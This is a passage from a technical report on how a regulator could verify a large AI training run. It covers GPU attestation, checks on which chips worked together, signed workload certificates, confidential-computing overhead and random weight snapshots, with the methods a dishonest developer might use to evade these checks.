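| Revoked chip certificate | Stop using the device and replace it | Remove the chip from the run, keep it for examination, and reopen its earlier reports |
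| Measurements do not match | Restart in production mode; replace the system if the mismatch remains | Ask whether engineers were using debugging mode, and treat the period as unverified until a new report passes |
| Wrong nonce | Try again, perhaps with another driver | Send a new nonce at once, and keep the failed report as possible evidence of an old one in reuse |
| No answer | Check the driver and the connection to NVIDIA | Find out whether the chip or an outside service failed |

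NVIDIA may revoke a chip's certificate months after the training, and the revocation date does not show when the problem began. If NVIDIA revokes a certificate on day 40, the chip's key could have leaked on day 5 or day 39. NVIDIA's results can include a reason for the revocation, and they include a warning if the certificate is only on hold. The reviewer would also need to ask NVIDIA when the problem began, and should doubt every report the chip produced after that date.

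A check can return no answer because the checking service is down or because the chip produced no report. If NVIDIA's checking service is down, Intel's service will not issue a combined result, and the nonce may expire during a long delay. The GPU may still have produced a signed report on time, and NVIDIA's tool can read evidence from a saved file, so the reviewer can collect the report now and finish the check later. If the chip produces no report, later work can't recover its state at that moment. The reviewer should then ask for repair records and compare them with power readings. In a cluster of 8,192 chips, a few that fail to report each week would be unremarkable, but hundreds that stop reporting together and resume together would need an explanation.

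### Who supplies the reference values

The standard procedure relies on NVIDIA at nearly every step. NVIDIA makes the chip and signs the firmware. As its *Architecture Overview* describes, it also runs the services that supply reference values, compare them with the evidence, and report revoked certificates. A domestic reviewer may accept this, since NVIDIA would risk its business by helping a customer cheat.

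A reviewer who wants more independence can run the comparison locally with NVIDIA's tool, which can apply the reviewer's own policy file and fetch reference values from a different address. The reviewer could approve only certain versions and keep a dated copy of every reference file, which would expose any later change. For sites without an internet connection, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which stores reference values and revocation data on the customer's premises. It requires an agreement with NVIDIA, which still supplies the reference values. Stored revocation data can also go out of date, so the reviewer would have to limit its age.

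To produce independent reference values, an outside laboratory would need access to the firmware's source code. It could inspect the code, compile it, hash the result and sign that hash as the approved value. If the chip reported the same hash, the reviewer would know that the chip was running the code the laboratory had read. NVIDIA has published the source of its kernel driver and its attestation tools, but Gu and colleagues found that most components behind confidential computing remain closed. A regulator would probably need a confidentiality agreement or a legal power to obtain their source code. NVIDIA already shares reference values for some of its switches and network cards in a standard format, CoRIM, which a laboratory could also use for the values it produces.

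The laboratory could vouch for the firmware but not for the chip that runs it. NVIDIA or a manufacturer might have kept a copy of the identity key, or built a circuit that reports the hash of approved firmware while the chip runs other code. Baker and colleagues want a way to scan a finished chip and check that its layout matches the published design, which they list as an open research problem.

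## Checking which chips worked together

Suppose all 8,192 accelerators in the example plan have returned valid reports of their identity and firmware. The reviewer then knows that 8,192 genuine chips exist and what firmware each was running when it reported, but not that these chips trained the model. The reports would be accurate even if the developer had directed the reviewer's requests to a compliant cluster that spent 50 days on weather simulations while another cluster, without logging firmware, did the training. They would also be accurate if the approved chips had done the run with the help of 500 others not listed in the plan.

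Baker and colleagues describe a mixed cluster, in which some chips follow the logging rules and others do not. The non-compliant chips could exchange data without logging it, and a non-compliant host could send unlogged instructions to a compliant accelerator. The reviewer therefore needs evidence about the connections between chips as well as the chips themselves.

### The links in a cluster

In each of the example's servers, the host connects to eight H100s over PCIe, a standard connection inside computers. The GPUs exchange results over NVLink, NVIDIA's own much faster connection, which runs through the NVSwitches. Anything going to another server, even one in the same rack, leaves through a network card and travels over InfiniBand or Ethernet. In newer designs, NVLink covers a whole rack. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs this way and uses InfiniBand or Ethernet between racks.

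Baker and colleagues put the bandwidth of a single accelerator's connections on the scale of terabytes per second, and that of the connections leaving a server at around 100 gigabytes per second. A chip that took part in the whole example run would have exchanged data with its neighbors in each of the 720,000 steps, while one that only answered attestation requests would have exchanged none.

### From one GPU to a whole server

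Confidential computing on a single GPU gives the user no access to NVLink. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that without NVLink, GPUs in confidential mode fell back on an ordinary network connection at about 10 megabytes per second. At that speed, moving the example model's 400 gigabytes of weights once would take 11 hours, while the plan allows only 6 seconds for a training step.

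NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode assigns all of a Hopper server's GPUs and NVSwitches to one confidential virtual machine. No other tenant shares the links, so the virtual machine can treat them as private. In NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, a tool requests reports from eight GPUs under one nonce and from four NVSwitches under another. It then checks that the connections between them match the expected layout. Users cannot change the policy files for these checks, so a reviewer with stricter rules would have to apply those rules separately.

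Confidential computing on GPUs now supports workloads spread over several GPUs. NVIDIA has a procedure for this on Hopper, and Intel (2026) lists single-GPU and multi-GPU attestation for the H100 and the newer B200. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that such workloads were not yet supported, citing the 2025 report by Petrie and colleagues, but that claim is out of date. Ansari's broader concern about scale still applies, because these products cover one server at a time.

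NVIDIA's B300 servers are more flexible because the owner can divide eight GPUs among several confidential virtual machines, in groups of 1, 2, 4 or 8. A host program called the Fabric Manager sets up the NVSwitches for each group, which takes 10 to 20 seconds. Yin and Wang started a group of two and, from inside the confidential virtual machine, copied data between its GPUs at 510 gigabytes per second, about 45 times the 11 gigabytes per second they measured between the host and a GPU. When they ran two such groups side by side, each virtual machine could detect only its own two GPUs.

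Each of these measurements was made only once, during a limited period of access to the hardware. Groups of four GPUs started correctly and passed attestation, but Yin and Wang did not run computations on them. A fault in the host's software blocked the test with all eight.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models on eight GPUs in a B200 server with confidential mode on. Training was 10 to 13% slower than with it off, which they attribute entirely to encrypting the traffic between GPUs. A similar slowdown across the example cluster would add roughly 5 to 7 days to the 50-day run. They did not measure traffic between servers, so the slowdown on a large cluster could be quite different.

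### The gap in the fabric's evidence

On the B300, a confidential virtual machine can verify the reports from its processor and GPUs, as well as the health and layout of the links it can see. Yin and Wang found that it cannot verify the Fabric Manager, the program that set up those links. The signed evidence does not identify this program, its configuration, or the routing tables in the NVSwitches, which determine where NVLink traffic can go. They conclude that the fabric works as a confidential resource but cannot yet be attested.

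In a conformity check, the developer often runs the Fabric Manager. Suppose the plan assigns four of a server's GPUs to the approved run and the developer keeps the other four for its own work. The reviewer would have no signed proof that the switches keep the two groups apart. NVLink traffic in this mode is encrypted, which should stop a GPU outside the group from reading it, but the reviewer would be relying on the encryption alone.

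A reviewer can avoid much of the problem by approving only whole servers. If all eight GPUs on the fabric belong to the run and have passed attestation, a hidden route has no other GPU in the server to reach. This adds little burden for a developer whose run needs thousands of GPUs anyway. As a more general solution, Yin and Wang suggest signing the routing tables and running the Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that can itself be attested.

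### Attesting a rack

A rack-wide fabric makes the routing tables more important, since a reviewer who approves part of a rack must rule out many more possible routes. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation, whose chips are in full production, also extends confidential computing to the rack. NVIDIA describes the NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 host processors. According to the news report *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, the system encrypts data on the fast links and provides hardware attestation. A cluster of 8,192 Rubin GPUs would fill 113 racks and part of another, so the reviewer would have 114 units to connect instead of 1,024.

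The evidence from the different parts of a rack still has to fit together. In June, Nertney and Gilson presented NVIDIA's approach to confidential computing across several machines, but said it was a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and NVSwitches as one trusted system.

For the switches in the older GB200 racks, NVIDIA lists this evidence as signed hashes of the NVSwitch firmware, the firmware of several supporting chips, the programs that start the switch's operating system, and some start-up settings. The list does not include routing tables. The reviewer needs a login to collect the reports, and in a developer's own data center, the developer's administrators would control that login. The reviewer should also supply a nonce with every request, because the switch will generate its own if the request leaves it out.

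### Connections between servers

NVIDIA supports attestation on three generations of its ConnectX network cards and on BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. Attestation shows a reviewer that a card is genuine and runs known firmware, but not which machines the card exchanged data with, because the same card with the same firmware could be plugged into a different network.

Software on the servers can provide some of this information. *C8s* (2026) describes a confidential version of Kubernetes, a widely used system for distributing work among servers. Each server produces a combined report on its processor and GPUs, which a service verifies. The servers communicate over encrypted connections tied to attestation. In principle, a reviewer could use such a system to determine which servers were allowed to join a cluster.

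Training traffic is harder to protect in this way. Large clusters usually send data straight from a GPU to the network card to avoid the delay of going through the host's memory. Yin and Wang leave that direct path to future work. Asad and Grunseid also leave out transfers between servers, which they describe as structurally harder under confidential computing. Sending the traffic through the host would be slow, since confidential mode cut the transfer rate between host and GPU on a B300 from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. In the example H100 cluster, the reviewer can get signed evidence about each of the 1,024 servers but much less about the traffic between them.

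### Tying the members together

If servers report separately, one can relay another's report as its own. Suppose the reviewer sends a nonce to server A, which lacks the logging firmware. Server A forwards the nonce to server B, a compliant machine, and returns B's signed report. The report is new and its signature is valid. It lists the identities of B's chips, but the reviewer would see nothing wrong if the developer had included B in the plan and kept it only for answering these requests.

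Baker and colleagues propose that compliant chips check one another. Before exchanging data, a chip would request a certificate from its neighbor, signed by the reviewer, showing that the neighbor is running the required logging software. A chip without a certificate could not join. The example cluster has 33.5 million possible pairs of chips, but each chip would only need to check the chips it communicates with directly. Accelerators would need new firmware, and the check would have to be fast enough not to delay the run.

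Alternatively, the main host could keep track of the chips in its cluster and include their identities in the signed workload certificate. The reviewer would compare this list with the plan to find added or missing chips. This requires less of the accelerators, but the list is only as reliable as the host software that writes it. If the developer could modify that software, they could leave the 500 extra chips off the list. The reviewer would therefore need attestation of the host as well.

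Either method could confirm the group's members on day 1 and miss a change an hour later. Baker and colleagues suggest using encryption, occasional challenges, electronic measurements of the link, or tamper-evident cameras to show that a connection has stayed in place.

Encryption can also prevent the relay. When a server joins, its approved software creates a new pair of keys and puts the hash of the public key in the signed report. The other servers then use that public key to set up their connections with it. Server A can still pass on B's report, but it cannot take B's place in training because it doesn't have B's private key. The method depends on B's software keeping the private key in protected memory and not forwarding the decrypted data, so the report must cover the software too.

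### A failed server on day 20

Members will also change for legitimate reasons. In a simplified version of the example run, only server 417 fails. It stops responding 10 hours into day 20, after step 279,600. The training program saves the weights every 500 steps, so the latest copy is from step 279,500. The developer brings in a spare, server 1,025, and the cluster repeats the last 100 steps.

An honest record of the change could look like this:

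| Entry | Time | Event | Accelerators in the run | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 1, 00:00 | Training starts | 8,192 | Signed list of all members and their reports |
| 2 | Day 20, 10:00 | Server 417 fails and training stops | 8,184 | Identities of the eight GPUs that left, and the error message |
| 3 | Day 20, 10:20 | Server 1,025 answers a new nonce from the reviewer | 8,184 | Reports on its host, GPUs, NVSwitches and network cards, with the hash of its connection key |
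| 4 | Day 20, 10:30 | The other servers delete 417's key and accept 1,025's | 8,192 | New signed list of members |
| 5 | Day 20, 10:35 | Training resumes from step 279,500 | 8,192 | Hash of the saved weights |

Each entry would also contain the hash of the one before it. If the developer later removed entry 2, the hash in entry 3 would no longer match the entry before it.

The finished run has 8,200 chip identities, although no more than 8,192 chips worked on it at once. A reviewer who compared only the total with the plan would suspect that eight chips were unapproved. The cluster also ran 720,100 steps to complete a 720,000-step run, and entries 2 and 5 account for the extra 100.

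The order of the entries matters because server 1,025 must pass attestation before it receives any weights. The reviewer's nonce shows that the report was made after 10:20, and the report's place in the chain shows that it came before the new list of members. If the report had arrived at 14:00, an unverified server would have been in the run for almost three and a half hours, and the reviewer would have to decide whether to accept that work or ask for more evidence. To save time, the approved plan could list the spare servers and include a rule on whether training may continue with fewer servers during a repair.

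The record must also cover what happens to server 417 after it leaves the cluster. A dishonest developer could report healthy servers as failed, one by one, and use them to build a second cluster. Sixty-four such servers would provide 512 GPUs, and each replacement would look normal by itself. The reviewer can compare the list of removed servers with repair orders and parts returned to the manufacturer, and require a new report and a new connection key before a repaired server rejoins. Finding chips that were never on any list requires other methods, which are part of the search for unlogged work.

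NVIDIA's attestation tools can supply some of the reports needed for a history of which chips took part in a run. Someone would still have to write the software that combines the reports into that history, and the reviewer would have to attest that software.

### Location and inventory checks

Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service, already keeps large-scale lists of chips. It covers over 100,000 data-center GPUs, about 12 times as many as the example cluster. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the service for neocloud providers (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. NVIDIA aims to combat smuggling, and customers use the service to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for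 Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no start date and no list of the chip models covered.

According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, the service assesses location from server telemetry and communication delays. Ansari explains the general method of using delays. A trusted server at a known place sends a challenge to the chip and times the signed reply. The signal cannot travel faster than light, so for a round trip of time *t*, with *c* as the speed of light,

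distance ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

If a chip replies within one millisecond, it is at most 150 kilometers away, because the signals can't travel faster than light. The actual distance is shorter, since signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light and the chip needs time to sign. A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen such servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

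Voltgrid News reports that a chip can be located to within about 20 miles at best, a figure it attributes to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That may be enough to show that a chip sold to one country has not ended up in another, but it is too coarse to reliably distinguish two data centers in the same city. Voltgrid News also reports that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

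A domestic reviewer would learn little about a training run from even perfect location data. The reviewer usually knows where the data center is and can visit it. Two chips in the same room may be working on different models, and a chip can switch from the approved model to another without moving. An inventory of 8,192 chips in one building also doesn't show that they formed one cluster.

NVIDIA's service also collects data on how busy each GPU is and on its NVLink and network connections, which is closer to what a reviewer needs. If server 417 supposedly failed on day 20 but its GPUs were busy on day 25, the developer would have to explain why. Missing readings would prove much less, since the developer controls the host and could block them.

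## Signing the code, data and resulting model

A list of genuine accelerators that worked together does not show which model they trained. To connect the cluster's work to the approved plan, the reviewer needs a workload certificate, which links the finished model to the code and data that produced it.

An auditor can often confirm that ordinary software came from its stated source code by compiling the code again and comparing the result with the program on sale. The Future of Life Institute points out that AI model weights can't be reproduced in this way. Small differences in rounding can cause two honest runs of the same training plan to produce different weights, and so different hashes. The link between the inputs and the weights therefore has to be recorded during the run.

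### From lodged hashes to a signed record

Before the run, the developer gives the reviewer hashes of the training program, its container, the settings and the data. A container is a package of the software libraries a program needs, sometimes with the program itself. Names and version labels are not precise enough to use instead of hashes. NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) warns that two machines can run different code under the same container label, such as "latest", because engineers can move the label to a new package at any time.

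At two bytes each, the example's 11.8 trillion tokens take up about 24 terabytes, spread over many files. The developer can hash each file, list the hashes in order, and hash the list. Changing any file, or the order of the files, would change the final hash.

A file normally can't be recovered from its hash, but a settings file may hold only a few numbers, so anyone with the hash could try likely settings until one matched. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to the file before hashing it, and reveals the number only if the reviewer needs to see the file.

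The certificate is then made in five steps:

1. The host starts a confidential virtual machine containing the certificate software. The processor measures this software, and the GPUs report their own firmware.
2. The certificate software loads the program, container, settings and data, and hashes each one as it loads.
3. The program trains the model.
4. The certificate software hashes the final weights before they leave the protected environment.
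5. It puts all the hashes into one record and hashes the record. The processor includes this last hash in its attestation report and signs the report.

The last step uses a field in the report that the running software can fill with its own data. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen et al., 2024) uses this field on Intel SGX, an older kind of trusted execution environment that protects a single program. Its "proof of training" contains hashes of the model, its architecture, the training data and the settings. One signature covers both this record and the identity of the software that wrote it, so a developer cannot attach a false record to a genuine attestation.

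The timing of the hashing also matters, because a developer could swap a file after the software hashes it on disk but before the training program reads it. Duddu and colleagues avoid this by reading each file into protected memory once, hashing it there, and giving the training program that copy. The example dataset would not fit in memory, but their system can also check files one at a time against a list of hashes.

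The certificate software also needs protection from the developer's training program, which runs on the same machine. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem for signed safety test results by running the untrusted code in a sandbox, a restricted area from which it cannot change earlier measurements.

### A certificate for the example run

Developers often need to change their code during a long run. Suppose the example developer finds a bug in the data-loading code on day 12. It submits the hash of a corrected program, and the reviewer accepts the amendment. Early on day 13, after step 173,000, the cluster stops and restarts with the new program. The run now has two certificates. The table shows the first four characters of each (invented) hash.

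| Item | Lodged with the reviewer | Certificate 1: steps 1 to 173,000 | Certificate 2: steps 173,001 to 720,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate software | 3c19 | 3c19 | 3c19 |
| Training program | a41f, amended to b7c0 | a41f | b7c0 |
| Container of libraries | 5e92 | 5e92 | 5e92 |
| Settings | 0d3b | 0d3b | 0d3b |
| List of data files | 91fe | 91fe | 91fe |
| Weights at the start | c6a8 | c6a8 | 2b77 |
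| Weights at the end | None | 2b77 | e05d |
| Record of cluster members | None | 48ac | f310 |

The reviewer first checks the signatures, the attestation reports and the hash of the certificate software, because the other rows cannot be trusted if the wrong software wrote them. The reviewer then compares the program, container, settings and data with the lodged hashes. To confirm the step numbers in the column headings, the reviewer also needs a separate record of each training step.

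The rows for the weights protect against training outside the certified run. Under the plan, training starts from random weights, which the developer generates and hashes in advance. If the developer had started from a model already trained on forbidden data, the hash of the starting weights in certificate 1 would not be c6a8. The starting hash in certificate 2 must match the final hash in certificate 1, 2b77. Otherwise the developer could have trained the model on something else during the pause. The same comparison works when the cluster restarts from saved weights after a fault, provided the certificate software hashed those weights when it saved them.

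Nobody can lodge the hash of the final weights in advance, so the reviewer compares e05d with the hash of the model the developer releases. Developers often release a compressed version, with each weight rounded to fewer bits, and its hash is completely different. In Schnabl and colleagues' procedure for this case, a protected environment loads the original model, compresses it, and signs the hashes of both versions together. The reviewer could then trace the released model back to e05d, and from there to the approved data.

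The final weights are also spread over many chips. Suppose the developer splits the model over 64 accelerators and trains 128 copies in parallel, using all 8,192. The copies hold the same weights at the end of each step, so the certificate software would need to hash only the 64 shards of one copy, on at least eight servers, and combine the hashes into a list, as with the data files.

Some training data, such as text that the model generates and then learns from during the run, does not exist when the reviewer approves the plan. The developer can submit the hash of the program that generates the text in advance, and the certificate software can hash the text as the model produces it. The reviewer would know which text the run used, but would have no earlier hash of that text to compare it with.

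### Working versions

AICert, an open-source tool from the startup Mithril Security, makes certificates for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The user writes a settings file naming the model, the dataset and the training options. According to Mithril Security's instructions, AICert then starts a virtual machine from a known operating system, connects to it over a link that depends on attestation, sends the settings, and waits for the tuned model and an attestation report. Millet's *AICert v1.0* explains that the certificate ties the new weights to hashes of the inputs, and that Mithril hopes to extend the method to full training.

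AICert's signing key is in a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in many computers. A cloud company usually provides the virtual TPM. If the example developer used AICert in its own data center, the developer might be running the virtual TPM itself. The reviewer would then need separate proof that the developer could not interfere with it.

EQTY Lab, another startup, uses the protected environments on Intel and NVIDIA chips. AIwire's *EQTY Lab, Intel, and NVIDIA Introduce Verifiable Compute AI Framework* (2024) describes a system that runs in a confidential virtual machine with H100 or H200 GPUs and records the data and code used in training and inference. The system issues a "lineage certificate" that anyone can check in a web browser, and can halt an AI system that lacks a required control. AnandP, an Intel vice president, writes in the post *Verifiable Compute* that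 customers can add a check by Intel's attestation service.

In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Morrison demonstrated the system on MindEye2, a research model that reconstructs images from brain scans. The record covered training, tuning, benchmarks and inference, and showed that the work took place on Intel and NVIDIA chips in North Carolina. An auditor could check the record without receiving the model or the data. Morrison put the overhead at 10% of the computing. EQTY Lab (2025) later announced that the system was running on Blackwell GPUs at SCAN, a British cloud provider. Neither source gives the size of a training run, and MindEye2 is far smaller than the model in the example plan.

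Duddu and colleagues published more detailed measurements from training six models inside SGX, on a processor without a GPU. The largest had 14.7 million parameters, about 14,000 times fewer than the example model. It took nearly 11 hours to train, and hashing and signing added 1.4 seconds. The highest overhead was 0.32%, for a tiny model that took 11 seconds from start to finish. These figures compare training in the protected environment with and without a certificate, so they exclude the overhead of the environment itself.

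Hashing should still be quick in a much larger run. Duddu and colleagues hashed a text dataset at about 500 megabytes per second. At that speed, one processor would need 13 hours to hash the example's 24 terabytes, but 1,024 servers sharing the work would finish in under a minute.

*Attestable Audits* certifies tests of a finished model. A reviewer would need this if the plan limited the model's score on, for example, a hacking test. The signed record contains the test result and hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The record goes into a public log, while the weights and the test questions stay secret.

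Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. The protected environment had no GPU, so the model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 instead of $0.12. They expect a version on GPUs with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about five times.

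### Checking work done on unprotected GPUs

Many GPUs still in use, such as the A100, have no confidential mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu et al., 2026) proposes a way to certify training on them by trusting only the host processor. A protected environment on the processor holds the weights and applies every update. The GPUs do the heavy calculations outside it, and the processor repeats a random sample of them to check the results.

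The system was designed for differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a model. The training software caps the influence of each record and then adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company that has promised a regulator to add it has a reason to cheat. In this system, the protected processor generates the noise, and the regulator receives a certificate at the end.

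For language models, this took 4.4 to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training on GPUs. Training entirely in the protected processor took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. Mathematical proofs of training need no trusted hardware, but Ge and colleagues report that the overhead of these proofs can exceed 1,000 times even for models with 10 million parameters.

The method can miss rare cheating because it checks only a sample of the steps. If the processor repeats 6% of the steps, it has about a 95% chance of checking at least one of 50 forged steps, but only a 6% chance of checking the forged step if there is just one. Ge and colleagues tested several attacks and found that forging fewer than 50 steps gained the company little or nothing, though they don't claim to have covered every possible attack. Their result depends partly on the cap on each record's influence, which ordinary training lacks,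 so it may not hold for the example plan.

Because of rounding, a GPU and a processor give slightly different answers even when both run the computation correctly. The check has to allow for these differences, so a dishonest company could also hide small changes within that allowance. To limit this, the system keeps a running total of the differences it finds and caps that total.

### NVIDIA's inventory of running software

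In November 2026, NVIDIA added k8s-aibom, a Google tool that lists the AI programs running on a cluster, to its cluster software. The tool watches Kubernetes, the system that distributes work among servers, and writes a bill of materials for each AI program it recognizes. Hardware does not appear to sign these lists. NVIDIA offers optional signing for the files that set up the cluster, but not for the list of what ran on it.

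According to *Securing the AI supply chain on GKE* (Messenger, 2026), the tool identifies programs from their container images, environment variables and command-line arguments. An entry is "declared" if the developer named the model explicitly and "inferred" if the tool worked out which model it was. A company looking for unregistered AI in its own departments has good reason to value declared entries more, but a reviewer has only the developer's word for a declared name, which could be false like the dataset label in the earlier example. Google's storage option prevents anyone from overwriting a stored list, but the list may already have been wrong when the tool wrote it.

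### What confidential mode costs

Hashing and signing add little overhead, so most of the overhead of producing a certificate comes from running the training in a protected environment. The table combines measurements by Yin and Wang on a B300 and by Asad and Grunseid on a server with eight B200s.

| Measurement | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, B300 | 1,574 trillion operations per second | 1,570 trillion | 0.998 of normal speed |
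| Host-to-GPU transfer, one context | 55.5 GB per second | 11.3 GB per second | About a fifth of normal speed |
| Host-to-GPU transfer, several processes | 55.6 GB per second | 34.2 GB per second | About three-fifths of normal speed |
| Training step, 41-billion-parameter dense model, 16-bit | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13% longer |
| Training step, same model, 8-bit | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24% longer |
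| Training step, 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11% longer |

(A context is the working state that a program sets up on a GPU. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token.)

Confidential mode barely slows arithmetic because the GPU blocks outside access to its own memory rather than encrypting it. Once data is in that memory, the GPU can process it at normal speed.

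Moving data between the host and the GPU is slower because the GPU cannot read the confidential virtual machine's memory directly. The processor encrypts the data with a key it shares with the GPU and copies it to a staging area in ordinary memory. The GPU then fetches and decrypts it. Yin and Wang measured a setup delay of about 330 microseconds per transfer, even for a few bytes. Transfers within one context run one at a time, so a thousand small transfers could take a third of a second in setup alone.

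Serving a language model involves many small transfers, because the GPU returns output to the host as it generates each token. Yin and Wang found that serving lost 13 to 27% of its throughput on the B300. In one test, changing one software setting recovered 57% of the loss, so part of it comes from software designed for ordinary GPUs.

Training needs much less data from the host. In the example, the tokens for one step come to 33 megabytes for the whole cluster, or about 4 kilobytes per accelerator. But the accelerators exchange far more data with each other, and the B200 encrypts that traffic as well. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by about 10 to 18%, which caused the slowdown in training.

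The paper's headline figure of 10 to 13% overhead for training in confidential mode leaves out the 8-bit result, which was 24%. That would add 12 days to a 50-day run. The paper explains that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the calculations but not the exchanges between GPUs, so the exchanges take up more of each step. However, the 8-bit run was slower than the 16-bit run even in normal mode, which suggests that the setup was not well tuned, and a better one might give a different figure.

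Neither study measured traffic between servers, which could add more delay because confidential mode sends it through the host. In the example, each accelerator holds 1/64 of the model and must combine its weight changes with those from the other 127 copies. With a common method, it would send about 12.5 gigabytes per step. Yin and Wang measured about 10 gigabytes per second between host and GPU on an H200, which is closely related to the example's H100. At that speed, the transfer would take 1.25 seconds of a 6-second step, though some of the transfer might overlap with the arithmetic.

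A standard called TDISP should eventually let GPUs and network cards exchange protected data without the staging area. EQTY Lab described Blackwell in 2025 as the first GPU capable of this kind of transfer. The transfer also needs support from other hardware and drivers, which Asad and Grunseid report was not yet shipping for their system in June 2026.

Confidential mode also disables NVIDIA's tools for timing and profiling individual GPU programs, since detailed timings could leak secrets. A reviewer would therefore need another way to measure the work inside a protected run.

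### What a valid certificate leaves open

A certificate does not show that the approved code is harmless. It would still be valid if that code unpacked a forbidden model hidden in its data. Morrison says EQTY Lab's system adds proof of "governance, correctness, and computation", but Duddu and colleagues make a narrower claim about correctness. They write that attestation can confirm that a developer ran a program for differential privacy, but not that the programmers implemented the method correctly.

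Someone therefore has to read the training program, the libraries in the container and the certificate software. Mithril Security accepts this for AICert and says users should inspect everything from the operating system to the web server. Amendments add to the work. When the example developer corrects its program on day 12, the reviewer has to read the changes while 8,192 accelerators either wait or keep running the faulty version.

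The data hash has a similar limit, since 91fe would match even if the lodged files held attack code. Duddu and colleagues suggest that a trusted outside organization certify where a dataset came from. They also show how a program in a protected environment can measure a dataset and sign the result together with the dataset's hash. In their tests, the program measured the proportions of different groups in the data, which added 0.36 to 2.05% to the processing time. A reviewer could use the same method to search the example dataset for attack code without seeing the text, but would find only attack code that the search program recognizes.

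Finally, a certificate doesn't rule out a second training run. The developer could train model e05d further without a certificate and offer the result through an online service, where customers never see the weights. Schnabl and colleagues partly address this with a design in which the service runs in a protected environment that checks the model's hash against the public log and signs each reply. Customers could then confirm they were using the certified model. The developer could still keep the uncertified model for its own use and never submit a certificate for it, so the reviewer also has to look for missing certificates.

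## Logging the model's weights while training runs

A workload certificate covers only the training that a developer runs under the certificate software. In 2023, Shavit proposed putting the record-keeping in the accelerator's firmware, so that the chip would save copies of any weights held in its memory, regardless of which program put them there. Each copy, or weight snapshot, would link the chip to the model it was training at that moment.

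### How a snapshot works

With the example model split over 64 accelerators, each chip's share is 3.125 billion weights, or 6.25 gigabytes. Shavit's design works as follows:

1. At every tick of the chip's clock, there is a tiny chance that the firmware interrupts the chip and freezes its work.
2. The firmware reads the part of memory that contains the chip's share of the weights. It sends a copy to the host, which saves it in the developer's own long-term storage.
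3. The firmware hashes the same part of memory.
4. It keeps the hash in permanent memory on the chip, where only the firmware can write, or signs the hash and sends it to a server the reviewer trusts.
5. The chip resumes work. If it sent the hash to a server, it first waits for the server to confirm receipt.

The reviewer sees only the hash at this stage, and the weights stay with the developer. The reviewer can later ask for the 6.25 gigabytes behind any hash and check the data against it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests giving regulators access to such logs only after either a set delay, by which time the developer's methods are less sensitive, or an incident, as with an aircraft's black box.

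Shavit's calculations use a rate of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, or one every 105 seconds across the 8,192 chips in the example. If the chips send their hashes to a server and that server fails, the next chip to take a snapshot will stop and wait, and the rest of the cluster will soon have to wait for it. Keeping the hashes on the chip avoids this and suits a data center with no outside connection. But removing a chip then also removes its hashes, so when server 417 fails on day 20, the reviewer has to read the records on its eight GPUs before anyone scraps them.

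### Why the moment must be random

If the firmware took every snapshot at noon, the developer could train a forbidden model all morning, load the approved model's weights just before noon, and switch back afterwards. At 55 gigabytes per second, loading a 6.25-gigabyte share takes about a tenth of a second, so one second's warning would be enough.

The developer can't anticipate an interrupt that starts inside the chip, as long as they can't predict the chip's random numbers. Shavit also considered having a trusted server request the snapshots. This would require fewer of them, but the developer could swap the weights before passing the server's request on to the chip.

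The chance of an interrupt also stays the same after each snapshot, so the developer never has a safe period. The drawback is that the snapshots are spread unevenly across chips. In the example, each chip takes five on average in 50 days, but about 55 of the 8,192 would take none. A reviewer has to allow for this when deciding how many chips to inspect.

### How one share can identify a run

Even if the firmware rounded each weight to one bit, a share of 3.125 billion weights could take 2^3,125,000,000 different values, so two different runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same share by chance.

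A share also depends on the whole run, because the chips exchange results in every training step. Changing the training data, its order, or the starting weights would change the numbers in the share. One chip's snapshot can therefore be evidence about a run that used thousands of chips.

Without other records, though, a reviewer can't tell from a share what data the developer used, or even how many other shares there were. The developer has to supply a training transcript that accounts for the snapshot, and the reviewer tests the transcript by repeating a short part of the run. Rounding differences would give the recomputed weights a different hash, so the developer must keep the original copy for comparison.

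A developer might also try to forge a transcript that leads to the right share. Shavit thinks this would be very difficult but has no proof. Since the reviewer has only one share, the forger can invent the other 63. Shavit expects this to help little if the share includes weights from more than one layer of the network. The invented weights would need a believable training history and would also have to produce exactly the results that shaped the real share.

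### What the chip needs

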